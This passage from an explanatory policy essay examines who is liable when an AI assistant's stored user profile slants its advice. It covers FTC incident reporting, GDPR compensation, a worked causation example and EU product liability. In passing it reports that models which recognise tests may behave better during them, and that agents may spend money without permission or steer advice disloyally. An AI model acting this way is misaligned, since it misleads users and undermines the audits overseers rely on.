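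An inspector still has to know what to look for, and models that recognise tests may behave better during them. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies report incidents to the FTC, such as an agent spending money without permission or departing badly from its instructions. These reports would reveal conspicuous failures but not slightly slanted advice, because neither the user nor the company would see it as an incident. Routinely testing random samples of advice, with and without the user's profile, would be a better way to find it.

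### Who answers when a profile causes harm

Suppose the woman turns the job down, regrets it, and learns a year later that the line about tradition was wrong. The first obstacle to compensation is the company's terms. According to the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, which collects such documents, Google's general terms cover the consumer version of Gemini, offer no warranties, and cap liability at $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. That is little for a lost career, though a company can't exclude every kind of liability by contract, especially in Europe.

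The GDPR entitles people to compensation, including for distress, from the organisation responsible for their data. In the leading case, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer which political parties people were likely to favour, and one resident who was offended by the result sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that distress doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness to be compensated, but the person must show that a breach of the GDPR caused actual damage.

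Causation is where the woman would struggle. Take the invented test in which the assistant advised staying in 70 of 100 runs with the entry for tradition and 45 of 100 without it. Assume that the entry never pushes the advice the other way. Of the 70 runs that ended in "stay", 45 would have done so anyway, so the entry was decisive in the other 25:

25 ÷ 70 = 0.36

There is a 36% chance that the entry produced the advice she received. In countries where a civil claimant must prove that her claim is more likely true than not, she would lose even with a perfect audit. Every other user in her position would lose for the same reason, although the entry changed the advice for about a third of those told to stay. She would also have to prove that she would have gone abroad if the assistant had advised it, and that she would have been better off.

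Individual lawsuits are therefore a poor way to hold a company to account for slight but widespread influence. Genasci Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that users can't see disloyal steering and usually lose too little to sue over it. A regulator, by contrast, can act on the 25-point difference without identifying which users it affected, and can set a fine that reflects the effect on all of them.

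Product liability will help in some cases. The EU's new directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. But the directive compensates only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, so it doesn't cover a user whose only loss is a salary they never earned. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which might have made other claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

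ZwillGen, the law firm that published Loomba and Leong's article, sees a wider risk that relying on this kind of law as agents take over professional work will replace a duty based on loyalty and judgement with one based on safety and defects. A human careers adviser who took a secret commission from the recruiter would have betrayed the woman even if the job turned out well, but an assistant that did the same might have no defect, because it would be working as its owner intended.
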